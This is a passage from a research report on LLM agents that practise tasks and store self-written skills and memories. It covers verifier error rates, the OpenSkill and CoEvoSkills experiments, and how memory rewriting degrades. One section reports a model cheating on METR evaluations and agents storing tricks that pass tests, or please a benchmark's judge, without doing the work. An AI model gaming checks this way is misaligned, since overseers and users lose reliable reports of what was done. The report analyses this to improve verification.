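Practice on a live system can do harm that Voyager never risked. During their tests on real websites, Zheng and colleagues noticed that the agent might take harmful actions, and they checked every action by hand before it ran. They also told the agent to avoid side effects during exploration, such as creating accounts or contacting people. Such precautions prevent an agent from practising many of the tasks people want done. For example, Zheng and colleagues discuss the task of requesting quotes for several cars. An agent that practised this on the live site would presumably send enquiries to real dealers when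 there was no actual buyer.

The agent can practise in a copy of the real environment. WebArena shows that this is possible for whole websites, and Wei and colleagues did all their training in containers. A copy can be reset after every attempt, and a bug planted in a copied repository never reaches a customer. For code, the copy can be nearly perfect because the agent works with the real files and tests.

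Copies of other systems leave more out. A cloned shop has no customers who complain and no bank that declines a payment. Its pages stay the same, while changes to the live site's layout can break a stored function that looks for a particular button. Making the copy may also require source code and administrator access, which an agent working on somebody else's site doesn't have. Even the repositories used in self-play leave out the person who reports a bug. Wei and colleagues chose not to generate written bug reports because a program can't easily judge their quality, so the model never practised working out what a vague complaint meant. Agents that set their own practice tasks tend to drift towards ones a program can check, as Voyager's curriculum did when it excluded building and trading.

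How much these omissions matter is unknown, because Zheng and colleagues built and tested each library on the same site. They built the WebArena libraries on its imitation sites and the others by exploring live websites. A more useful test for a company would build a library in a copy of its system and then measure it on the real one. The test should also include a second agent that uses the same amount of computation to practice on users' past requests in the copy, since this is the easiest alternative to letting the agent choose its own tasks.

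## How much depends on a clean interface and a reliable check of success?

Voyager could choose its own practice tasks partly because it had an exact list of the items it was carrying and could check whether each task had succeeded. Both came from Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that made it easy to control a Minecraft character and read the state of the game. An agent that works through a web browser or a company's desktop programs rarely has an interface this good, and it often has no reliable way to check whether it has succeeded.

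### What Mineflayer did for Voyager

A person killing a spider in Minecraft has to spot it, often in the dark, turn towards it, get within reach, time the blows and then find whatever it dropped. Voyager's program needs only one call, `killMob(bot, "spider")`, which attacks the spider and collects the drop, with a default time limit of 300. Other functions also remove the need for timing. `bot.fish()` stops when the character has caught a fish, and `bot.sleep()` lasts until sunrise. The pathfinder walks the character to any given coordinates.

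Reading the game's state was just as easy. GPT-4 received the inventory as a list of item names and counts, the position as three coordinates, and the names of the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks. Even missing information was marked: if the character had not yet opened a chest, the text gave its contents as "Unknown". A web page gives an agent far less certainty. It may still be loading, a button may look active when it is not, and a message confirming an order may appear before the bank has approved the payment.

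Wang and colleagues acknowledged this advantage. They did not compare Voyager with agents that see the screen's pixels and control the game with low-level commands, because they considered that unfair. They wrote that they were not trying to solve 3D perception or motor control. In principle, Voyager could do the planning for an agent that plays from the screen, if that agent offered functions to call, but they did not try this. Their results therefore show what GPT-4 could learn when perception and motor control were already handled.

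The interface also made GPT-4's mistakes easy to find. For example, calling a function that did not exist stopped the program with an error. On a website, the equivalent mistake might be clicking the wrong link, which opens another page without an error.

Nobody has measured how much worse Voyager would do without Mineflayer. The NetHack and *SkillWeaver* results suggest that a good interface helps a lot, but neither provides a figure that would apply to an office agent.

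### Adding screenshots

Smyth and Suglia tested whether images would help the agent. In each round, their software placed a camera at the character's head and gave the picture to the model in all three of its roles: choosing tasks, writing code and judging success. The agent still acted through Mineflayer and received its inventory as text. The experiment therefore shows what images add to a clean interface, not how the agent would perform with images alone.

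Screenshots made almost no difference to gathering resources. GPT-4o took 9, 19 and 27 rounds to make wooden, stone and iron pickaxes with screenshots, and 11, 19 and 25 without them. This is unsurprising, since the text already contained everything the agent needed for these tasks.

Images made it possible to attempt building, which Voyager's curriculum had ruled out because the verifier had no visual input. Smyth and Suglia asked the agent to build five kinds of structure, ten times each, and checked every result by hand. It succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts: seven poles, six staircases, two walls, two pyramids and one Nether portal. A staircase is more complicated than a wall, but the staircase prompt described the shape as three adjacent pillars of different heights, while the wall prompt included no such description. The agent could not reliably break a structure into steps by itself, and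 it had to write a whole program before it received any feedback.

The effect of uneven terrain is unclear. The agent succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts in a flat world and 6 of 25 in a normal one, where it often failed because it couldn't find a level place to build. But when it chose its own building projects, it succeeded more often in normal worlds (45%) than in flat ones (33%).

The new verifier's view also depended on where the character was standing, a problem the old verifier didn't have. The prompt included an instruction to move to a good viewpoint after building, but Smyth and Suglia report that the viewpoint was sometimes poor. The verifier passed 20 builds, but only 18 had succeeded. Both errors were pyramids, and a picture from one side can't show whether the far side is finished.

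### When the interface changes

A stored skill also depends on the interface staying the same. Voyager's new-world test changed the map and emptied the inventory but kept the same functions and item names, so it did not measure how well a skill library works after the software it controls is updated.

Jiang and colleagues consider it a basic weakness of skills stored as code that they can break when a programming interface or page layout changes. They compare two ways of storing a step in a flight search. An instruction to fill in the departure field should still work after a redesign, because the model can look for that field on the new page. An instruction to click the element with the identifier `departure-input` fails as soon as a developer changes that identifier. However, a model has to interpret the first instruction every time, which uses tokens and reintroduces the variation that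 code was supposed to remove.

Some failures are easy to notice. If a function can't find the button it needs to click, it stops with an error, and the agent can do the step by hand. Other failures produce no error. Suppose an accounting service starts reporting amounts in cents instead of dollars. A stored function that copies the amounts into a report as dollars will still run, and a check that the report exists and contains numbers will still pass, even though the amounts are 100 times too large.

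Voyager's design suggests one way to limit the damage. Its stored programs share a small set of primitives, so if a game update changed how mining works, the designers could repair `mineBlock` once and restore every skill that calls it. A company could similarly maintain shared functions for common operations, such as looking up a customer or submitting a form, and have the agent build skills from them. Repairing a shared function would not fix details written into the skills themselves, such as the item names in Voyager's programs.

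### Mistakes with perfect information

Voyager's verifier had exact information about the game and still made mistakes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent had killed a spider and its inventory contained string, which spiders drop, but GPT-4 did not recognise the string as a sign of success. They call such failures occasional and do not give a rate.

This was a false rejection, which does limited harm. The agent spends more rounds on a task it has already done and may lose a working program. A false acceptance does more harm because it adds a failed program to the library, where later searches can find it.

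The verifier's instructions, which Smyth and Suglia reprint, also allow false acceptances. A full hunger bar counts as proof that the agent has eaten, although the bar might have been full beforehand. For a planting task, farmland and wheat nearby count as proof, so an agent standing next to somebody else's field could pass. These errors are possible because the verifier is given only the state after the program has run. If the task is to mine three logs and the agent already has three, a program that does nothing leaves an inventory that meets the requirement.

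Comparing the state before and after would prevent most of these errors, but not all, because even an exact record of the current state doesn't show everything that happened. In Minecraft, for example, a dead spider doesn't always drop string, so the inventory can look the same whether or not the agent killed one.

In one example from the instructions, the task is to put "useless items" into a chest, and the verifier fails the agent because more than 20 inventory slots are still occupied. The goal is vague, so someone had to choose the limit of 20. An agent asked to tidy a shared folder would need a similar rule, and it could still remove files that people wanted while meeting that rule.

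### How many faulty skills get through?

A verifier's effect on a library depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how accurate the verifier is. Suppose a share p of attempts succeed, and the verifier passes a share t of the successes and a share f of the failures. The faulty share of the skills it admits is

faulty share = (1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed, it admits 57 good skills and 8 faulty ones, so 12% of the new skills are faulty. If only 20 succeed, it admits 19 good skills and 16 faulty ones, so 46% are faulty. The faulty share rises because more attempts fail, even though the verifier's error rates stay the same.

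The table gives the faulty share for other cases, with t fixed at 95%.

| Attempts that succeed | f = 20% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 12% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 46% | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | 80% | 50% | 17% |

VoyagerVision's pyramid task is a very small real example of an unreliable success check. Two of ten attempts succeeded, and the verifier passed two of the eight failures. If it also passed both successes, as the results suggest, half of the pyramids it accepted were faulty. It accepted no faulty builds of the simpler structures.

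This is a problem for any agent that practises on tasks at the edge of its ability, because it fails at those most often. The self-play system from the previous section rewarded the model most for planting bugs that about one repair attempt in eight could fix. With the verifier in the example, 60% of the accepted repairs for such bugs would be wrong. Self-play can use tasks this hard because it checks repairs with the repository's own tests, which should have a much lower f than a model's opinion.

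Retries add to the problem. Suppose Voyager faces a task with a 20% chance of success in each round, and feedback does not improve that chance. With one round, it has a 16% chance of storing a faulty program. With up to four rounds, that rises to about 38%. The reason to retry is that feedback should raise the chance of success from round to round. If it doesn't, extra rounds mostly give the verifier more chances to accept a faulty program.

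Lowering f, the share of failures the verifier accepts, matters much more than raising t, the share of successes it accepts. At a 20% success rate and with f at 20%, even if the verifier never rejected good work, 44% of the work it accepted would still be faulty. To reduce that to 5%, f would have to fall to about 1.25%, or one failure in 80. A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, since only 4% of failures would then pass both. A second call to the same model with the same information would help less, because it would tend to repeat the first call's mistakes.

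The formula also counts a skill as good if it worked once. A program such as Voyager's `craftWoodenPlanks`, which works only when the agent already has a log, can pass an accurate check and fail later.

### Even tests written by people go wrong

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues on which the self-play model was tested. Each issue comes with tests that decide whether a proposed fix works. OpenAI examined 138 issues that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 issues, or at least 16% of the full set.

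These were false rejections, so they made models look worse than they were. In a skill library, false rejections would discard good skills, which would also raise the faulty share of those that remain. In the example with a 60% success rate, if t fell from 95% to 50%, the faulty share would rise from 12% to 21%. An agent that revises its skills would also keep changing a correct skill until it matched some accidental detail of the test.

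Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, show how much false acceptances can matter. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The higher figure, about 24 times the lower, must be the one that counts those runs as successes, because counting them can only raise the result.

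A skill library would make such cheating more persistent. If an agent finds a way to pass a test without doing the work, and that test determines which procedures are kept, the agent will store the trick and use it again. Jiang and colleagues warn that agents practising without outside checks may settle on procedures that exploit quirks of their environment. A mild version has already appeared in ContinualSkillBench, in skills that contain advice on how to please the benchmark's judge.

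### Is verification the reason that game skills work?

Self-written skills helped Voyager but lowered scores in SkillsBench. Jiang and colleagues suggest that verification explains the difference. In their account, Voyager and Eureka, a system that writes scoring formulas for training simulated robots, succeed because they run each attempt in a restricted environment and get dependable feedback. The skills in SkillsBench were not tested this way before use. If this is right, verification matters more than whether the task is a game or real work, and an agent with a good enough check should be able to write useful skills for office work.

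They present their readings of the SkillsBench results as hypotheses, not causal conclusions, and note that the benchmark had not been peer-reviewed. They also used its earlier version, in which self-written skills had almost no effect on average.

The comparison cannot settle the question, because the two settings differ in many other ways. Voyager had primitives, a curriculum, several attempts at each task and a game that GPT-4 already knew well. Its check was also less mechanical than the account suggests, since GPT-4 made the final decision. Minecraft supplied an exact description of the result, which made that decision easy for most of the tasks the curriculum allowed. In this way, a clean interface helps make a check reliable. VoyagerVision's verifier started to pass failed work once it had to judge from a picture.

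A better experiment is to keep the SkillsBench tasks and add verification. Two systems from 2026 do this by having an agent write its own tests.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song et al., 2026) starts with only a task description and its accompanying files. A research agent searches the web for documentation and examples, and one model session uses them to write one to four skills. A separate search looks for facts that could expose a mistake, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, the result of a small calculation, or the documented format of a library's output. A second model session turns these facts into a test program. This session has access to the files that the skills produce, but not to the code or the reasoning behind them, so it is less likely to share the first session's assumptions.

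If a test fails, the writer receives the failed checks and revises the skills, up to three times. Another model classifies the failure as a probable bug or a probable gap in knowledge, and a gap can trigger another web search. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden until the final evaluation, and the software removes the benchmark's name from every search so the agent can't look up the answers.

OpenSkill's skills raised the pass rate of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from 25.5% without skills to 43.6%, close to the 44.5% for curated skills. With GPT-5.2 in Codex, the rate rose from 25.0% to 42.1%, against 44.8% for curated skills. Skills written in a single pass, without research or tests, lowered Opus 4.6's score slightly but raised GPT-5.2's by about seven points. Unverified skills can therefore help, though OpenSkill's did considerably better.

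Yan and colleagues also compared the agent's tests with the hidden ones on 84 tasks.

| | Passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the agent's tests | 33 | 25 |
| Failed the agent's tests | 8 | 18 |

Of the 58 tasks that the agent's tests approved, 25 (43%) had actually failed. In the formula, p is 49%, t is 80% and f is 58%. With no check at all, 51% would have been faulty, so the agent's tests were only slightly better than accepting everything. The link between test results and true outcomes is statistically significant but far too weak to be the only basis for deciding which skills to keep, although Yan and colleagues conclude that it is strong enough.

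The true failure rate may be higher. According to the paper, a task counted as passed only if every test passed in every run. But 49% of tasks passed, so under that rule the average pass rate would have been at least 49%, not the reported 43.6%. If both figures come from the same runs, they fit together better if one successful run out of five was enough. An approved skill would then fail more than 43% of the time when used once.

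The 25 false acceptances varied in severity. In 12, the work passed 81% of the hidden tests on average but missed a few edge cases. In 11, it was only about half right, for example a correctly formatted file with the wrong numbers. The last two, a search for similar chemicals and a code translation, passed none of the hidden tests. Whether a near miss is acceptable depends on the job, since a report with one badly formatted date is usually still useful but a tax return with one wrong total is not.

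The number of tests, and even the range of things they check, is a poor guide to how many failures they will catch. In a sample of 15 tasks, a model judged that the agent's tests covered 120 of the 135 things the hidden tests were meant to check, and the agent typically wrote more than three times as many tests as the benchmark's designers did. But a test can check the right thing and still have the wrong expected answer, or accept too wide a range of answers.

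### Why weak tests could still help

OpenSkill did well despite its weak tests because it didn't use them to keep bad skills out. It kept the latest version of each skill even if that version never passed. The tests helped by giving the writer specific problems to fix, and a report of a missing column can be useful even if the test suite as a whole can't distinguish good work from bad. Voyager's verifier both gave GPT-4 feedback and determined which skills were stored, and the second role requires much greater accuracy.

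It is hard to tell from SkillsBench how much the tests helped, because OpenSkill also had web research that the single-pass skills did not. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of each on SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning puzzles such as working out which player is the spy. Opus 4.6 scored 74.5% with skills written without research or tests, 80.6% with research alone, 80.8% with tests alone and 82.7% with both.

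However, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% on the same puzzles with no skills at all. Adding unverified skills lowered the score, and the tests and research mostly undid that harm, leaving a net gain of about one point. More testing lowered the score again, to 79.9% with five rounds of revision and 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting, as the skills came to fit the agent's own tests instead of the puzzles. Differences of two or three points could be chance, but a decline is what one would expect when an agent keeps revising its skills to pass an inaccurate check.

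### One bit from the real test

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from a team that shares some members with OpenSkill's, describes a closely related system that uses the benchmark's real tests while developing skills. As in OpenSkill, one model session writes skills and another writes tests without seeing the skills' code. The first session revises its skills until they pass the second session's tests. The system then runs the skills again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests, which return only pass or fail. After a fail, the second session has to write harder tests without being given details of the failure, and the process repeats. The system can run the hidden tests up to five times per task.

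The table compares the two systems, both with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on SkillsBench.

| | OpenSkill | CoEvoSkills |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Skills written in one pass | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Anthropic's skill creator, with self-testing | 34.7% | 34.1% |
| The full system | 43.6% | 71.1% |
| Curated skills | 44.5% | 53.5% |
| Help from the hidden tests | None | Pass or fail, up to five times |

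CoEvoSkills gained 40.5 points over no skills, while OpenSkill gained 18.1. The hidden tests probably explain much of the gap, but CoEvoSkills also allows up to 15 repairs in response to its own tests, compared with three for OpenSkill, and starts with background documents instead of searching the web. The baselines differ by several points too, so the experiments were not identical even where they appear to match.

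Zhang and colleagues accurately describe their method as working without access to the content of the hidden tests. But it does receive a pass-or-fail result, which the system uses to decide when to stop and which version to keep. None of the five baselines received this result, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the agent's own tests. The researchers did run the finished skills five more times, so a skill that had passed once by luck would not keep its full credit.

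The published averages also show that when a skill passed the agent's own tests, it usually failed the hidden tests. The system consults the hidden tests only after the agent's own tests have passed, and it stops at the first success. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2.4 consultations per task. At most one per task can be a pass, so at least 1.4 out of 2.4, or 58%, were failures.

This share of faulty skills is higher than OpenSkill's 43%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The hardest tasks go through the cycle several times and so contribute more failures, and some skills may have worked on the first run and failed on the second. Even so, in both systems roughly half the skills that passed the agent's own tests were faulty. In CoEvoSkills, unlike OpenSkill, something outside the agent corrected the mistake.

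The improvement over successive rounds fits this explanation. Skills written in the first pass gave no improvement over having none. The pass rate then rose to 44% after two rounds, 63% after three and 75% after five. Anthropic's skill creator also drafted, tested and revised its skills at least three times in this experiment, but it judged its own work and gained only 3.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people can, but the comparison favours the agent. It developed each skill on the same task used for the final score, with the hidden tests available to confirm success. The people who wrote the curated skills had no such opportunity to tune them to one agent. The agent's skills also helped other models, raising Claude Haiku 4.5 from 10.4% to 54.5% on the same tasks. The skills therefore contain something useful about those tasks, but it is unclear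 whether they would help with new ones. Voyager's library passed a harder test, since the agent used it to make items it had not made before.

These results suggest that a reliable check can make self-written skills useful outside games. The evidence is strongest for checks from outside the agent, as in CoEvoSkills and the earlier experiment in which GPT-5.5 revised its skills using a benchmark's test results. OpenSkill's success shows that good sources of information and specific complaints can also help a great deal, even when the check is poor. Verification is therefore probably one of several reasons Voyager's skills worked, along with the primitives and the repeated attempts. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately on real work.

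### Making real work easier to check

Outside benchmarks there's no hidden test, but some work has a natural substitute. A user can accept or reject a result, accounts can be checked against a bank statement, and a customer can return a wrong order. CoEvoSkills needed only 2.4 yes-or-no answers per task on average, which a person could plausibly give for a weekly job. The answers would have to be right, though. If a busy user accepts a faulty report without reading it, that acceptance looks like real evidence of success.

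An organisation can also give its agent some of what Mineflayer gave Voyager. If an agent files expense claims through a website, the check can query the accounting database instead of reading the confirmation page. Comparing the records before and after would catch a skill that did nothing because an identical claim already existed. Jiang and colleagues propose treating a new skill like a change to a software product, testing it on tasks the agent did not use while writing it before adding it to the library. This would catch some skills that fit only the case they came from.

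The owner should also test the verifier on work known to be wrong and measure the fraction that passes, f, because overall accuracy is not enough. If the verifier passes none of n such failures, the owner can be 95% confident that f is below roughly 3/n. To reach the 1.25% that the earlier example called for, the verifier would have to reject all of about 240 known failures.

Few offices keep 240 failed jobs on file, but they can make some by changing a total, deleting a row or swapping two customers' names in good work, much as the self-play system planted bugs. A verifier that misses many of these errors is unfit to screen what enters a skill library. Even a verifier that catches them all may miss agents' own errors, which tend to look more plausible than random damage, so the owner should add real failures to the collection as people find them.

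## How do errors build up in a library?

A verifier that sometimes passes failed work will let faulty skills into a library. The harm they do depends on how the agent uses them. Later skills that call a faulty skill inherit its fault, and an agent that reads a faulty record may copy the mistake. Correct records can also become faulty, because many agents rewrite their records into general lessons and may lose or distort something each time.

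### When skills call faulty skills

In the previous section's example, a verifier admitted 57 good skills and 8 faulty ones, so 12% of the library was faulty. Suppose the agent now writes a skill that calls five of these. If the faults are independent, the chance that all the called skills are sound is

(1 − q)^n

where q is the faulty share and n is the number of skills called. Here that is (57/65)^5, or about 52%. If the verifier passed only 2% of failed attempts instead of 20%, the faulty share would be 1.4% and the chance would rise to 93%. The gap widens as skills build on each other. If each of the five skills calls five more, the new skill depends on 30 others, and the chance that all of them are sound is 2% with the first verifier and 66% with the second.

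Faults are rarely independent, though. In a Minecraft library, many programs need planks or a furnace, so 30 calls may lead to only a dozen different programs. This makes any one skill less likely to depend on a faulty program, but a single faulty program can break a large part of the library. Faults also tend to share a cause. If the model has misunderstood what a column in a database means, all the skills it writes for that database may be wrong. In the extreme case, where the five called skills are either all sound or all faulty, the new skill calls only sound skills 88% of the time and only faulty ones the other 12%.

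Testing a new skill also tests the skills it calls. Voyager ran every program before storing it, and a program that called a broken one would usually have failed its own task. The skills called by programs that pass are therefore more reliable than the formula suggests. The test still misses faults that appear only in some conditions. For example, a program that calls `craftWoodenPlanks` could pass and then fail the next time the agent has no log.

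Minecraft limits the damage because most failures show up immediately. If a program that should smelt iron fails, the inventory contains no iron ingots, and GPT-4 reads the inventory in the next round. GPT-4 can then write that step from primitives instead of calling the program again. Voyager has no mechanism for removing the faulty program, but each use of it wastes only a few rounds.

At work, a fault can stay hidden for much longer than in a game. Suppose an agent adds ten skills a week, and two of each week's ten call a function that converts currencies at an outdated rate. If someone notices after eight weeks, people have to check 16 skills and every report they produced. Programmers call the extra work that hurried code causes later "technical debt". A library can build up a similar "skill debt", which is the checking and repair that its owner puts off whenever the agent stores a skill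 without a proper test. Skill debt grows with the number of skills that depend on the fault and with the time before anyone finds it.

These figures illustrate the risk but don't measure it. The Voyager paper doesn't report how many stored programs were faulty or how often stored programs called each other. A fault can't spread through a skill that nothing calls, and LEGO-Prover and TroVE hardly ever reused what they had stored. Since most public skills are standalone instruction files, deployed agents are probably more at risk from copying a skill's mistakes than from calling a faulty skill.

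### When an agent copies a faulty record

Many agents search for records of similar past tasks and put them in the model's input as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The paper calls this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but when the stored output is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the harness also stores the new output, later searches can find the same mistake in two places.

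Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding new records. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path over three seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. The agents started with 100 or 180 records and had between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks.

| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
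|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only work that matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though the difference was clear only for the first two agents. Storing only successful work was best for all three. This strict rule represents a careful human reviewer, but the experiment checked work against the benchmarks' answers instead of using people, so the results show what an almost perfect verifier could achieve.

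The language model was a poor filter. On the hospital tasks it admitted about 1,780 records, although the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. At least 58% of the admitted records must therefore have been wrong. Accuracy was still nearly twice as high as with the original 100 records, so a memory can be useful even when most of its records are wrong. In driving, where the 180 starting records were all correct, adding records through the same kind of filter made the agent perform worse than adding none.

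A record can hurt performance because it is wrong or because it doesn't suit the task. To separate these effects, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with an error-free version that retrieved the same past situations but had the correct path in place of each stored one. The agent did worse than this version at the start. When it stored everything, or whatever the language model approved, the gap grew during the run, as one would expect if errors were spreading. When it stored only successful paths, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than the error-free version.

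Voyager was exposed to this problem too, because each prompt asking GPT-4 for a new program included five stored ones, which GPT-4 could imitate as well as call. Its verifier offered some protection. An office agent that saves every report as a template for the next follows the "add everything" rule.

### When rewriting spoils a correct record

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different group from CoEvoSkills') tested whether consolidated lessons stay useful as the model keeps updating them.

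One experiment used 19 puzzles modelled on the ARC-AGI tests, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without any memory. It then went through them repeatedly, updating its written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution available to ensure it had good material to learn from. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

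The fall from 100% is somewhat exaggerated, because they chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those successes would have been lucky. They repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The standard deviations are about 5 points, so the drop to 55.1% could be chance, but the further drop to 38.5% is almost certainly real.

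On other tasks, the lessons helped at first. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4-mini completed 64% of 50 test purchases with lessons from 8 earlier examples. With lessons from 128 examples, it completed 20%, the same as with no memory. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, performance peaked after about 20 steps and then declined through step 100, sometimes falling below the level without memory.

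More capable models also had this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full control over their own memory in a coding harness. The models could inspect, revise or delete any entry while working through a long series of grid puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
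| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best point is to be expected, because the highest of many scores is usually partly luck. Comparing the final scores with those from no memory avoids this problem. After 400 steps of experience, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 10 points lower than with no memory, GLM 5.2 scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 8 points higher. So long-run consolidation did not always do harm, but it left only one of the four models better off than having no memory.

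The lessons went wrong in several ways. The model sometimes combined puzzles that needed different rules, and it dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. When the agent saw only one family of puzzles, its lessons fitted those examples so closely that they failed on simple variations. One WebShop lesson encouraged the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything, and removing that lesson alone raised the success rate.

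The researchers kept the stream of puzzles the same and changed the information and actions available to GPT-5.4 when it updated its memory, to find out which part of the process caused the damage.

| What the agent does with its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds new lessons only, and sees earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never edits them | 64.0% |
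| Adds new lessons only, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw solutions | 76.6% |

Faulty old lessons seem to do more damage by influencing the new lessons the model writes than rewriting does, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting recovered 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the worst and best methods, while hiding the earlier lessons recovered another 20. Deletion helped, which suggests that the agent was better at recognising a bad lesson than at fixing it.

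Keeping raw records also worked well outside the puzzles. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the raw records in its input, and 85% with the best of the four consolidation settings compared. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 79%, 92% and 83%. On AppWorld, however, the best consolidated lessons beat the full set of raw records for two of four models.

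Voyager avoided this kind of decay because it never rewrote its programs, which also meant it never repaired them. When a model does edit a program, the harness can run it again and compare the results, but a lesson written in prose has no equivalent test unless someone builds one.

### When a mistake comes back in a new lesson

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove the mistake. Suppose an agent learns to always choose the cheapest product, and its owner deletes this rule after a week. The records of that week still show the agent buying the cheapest product every time, so a model looking for patterns in them may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

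Researchers compared several kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, using Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. They ran each agent through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then tested it on new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that kept raw records succeeded on 53.5% of tasks, those that kept only lessons on 49.0%, and those that kept both on 49.3%. A basic agent with no memory averaged about 41%, so despite the paper's title, stored lessons usually helped, though less than the records they came from.

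Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's own method, Anti-Persistence, averaged 59.9%. It stores past attempts with their outcomes. For each new task, it either shows the agent some of these records or has the model write advice from them, which it deletes when the task ends. To test whether the deletion mattered, they ran a version that kept the advice for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Advice deleted after use | Advice kept |
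|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Deleting the advice worked better in all four cases, and by a wide margin for the weaker model. This doesn't prove that errors were producing more errors, since the old advice might have done harm just because it didn't fit the new task.

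The direct evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons is weaker. The researchers flagged a lesson if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They then looked at later lessons written from records in which the agent had seen a flagged lesson. In most of the six settings, these later lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. However, if a type of task is hard, both earlier and later lessons about it will be flagged for that reason. The researchers acknowledge such confounding and don't claim that the old lessons caused the new ones to fail.

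Another of their experiments suggests that one bad skill may not do much immediate harm. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded about 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with useful skills, and 20% with skills that contained a wrong rule. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the useful skills and about one fewer with the wrong ones, and a loss of one task could easily be chance. If errors do build up, they probably do so more through repeated use and rewriting than through the first mistake.

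These results seem to conflict with the hospital and driving experiments, where storing every raw record made agents worse. The difference is probably in what the records contained. In those experiments, the agent retrieved its past outputs as examples to follow, with nothing to show which were wrong. Zhang and colleagues mostly used correct solutions or expert demonstrations, and Anti-Persistence stores whether each attempt succeeded. Raw records are therefore a good default when they are correct or carry a reliable label.

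### Repairs that need no verdict on success

One way to limit these errors, even when the harness can't tell whether a task succeeded, is to delete records that the agent hasn't retrieved recently. In the hospital, driving and network experiments, this reduced the memory by 60 to 85% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. It mainly saves space, since a faulty record that the agent retrieves often will survive. It would also delete a sound procedure that the agent needs only once a year, such as closing the annual accounts, so the owner should protect some skills from automatic deletion.

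Keeping old versions of each skill also helps. If an update makes a skill worse, the owner can restore the earlier text and find out which tasks used the bad version. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) traced 394 wrong answers from a system that remembers conversations containing text and images. They found that 62% of the errors began before the model started to answer: 34% when the system searched its memory, 18% when it wrote a record and 10% when it updated one. A faulty record could still look like good evidence, because the model quoted it to support its answer. Their repair method checks earlier versions of a record for facts that an update has dropped. The percentages may not apply to skills, since this system stored facts, but a skill library could keep the same kind of history.

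A more ambitious approach is to hold lessons back until there is enough evidence for them. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, first measured how many stored lessons do harm. They took the memories that four existing systems had built, split them into single claims and removed one claim at a time. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three series of tasks, they found that between 12% and 33% of the claims lowered the agent's later scores. They counted a claim as harmful only if the 95% confidence interval for its effect was entirely negative. Only about 2.5% of claims with no effect should meet that test by chance, so most of the claims they counted as harmful probably did lower scores.

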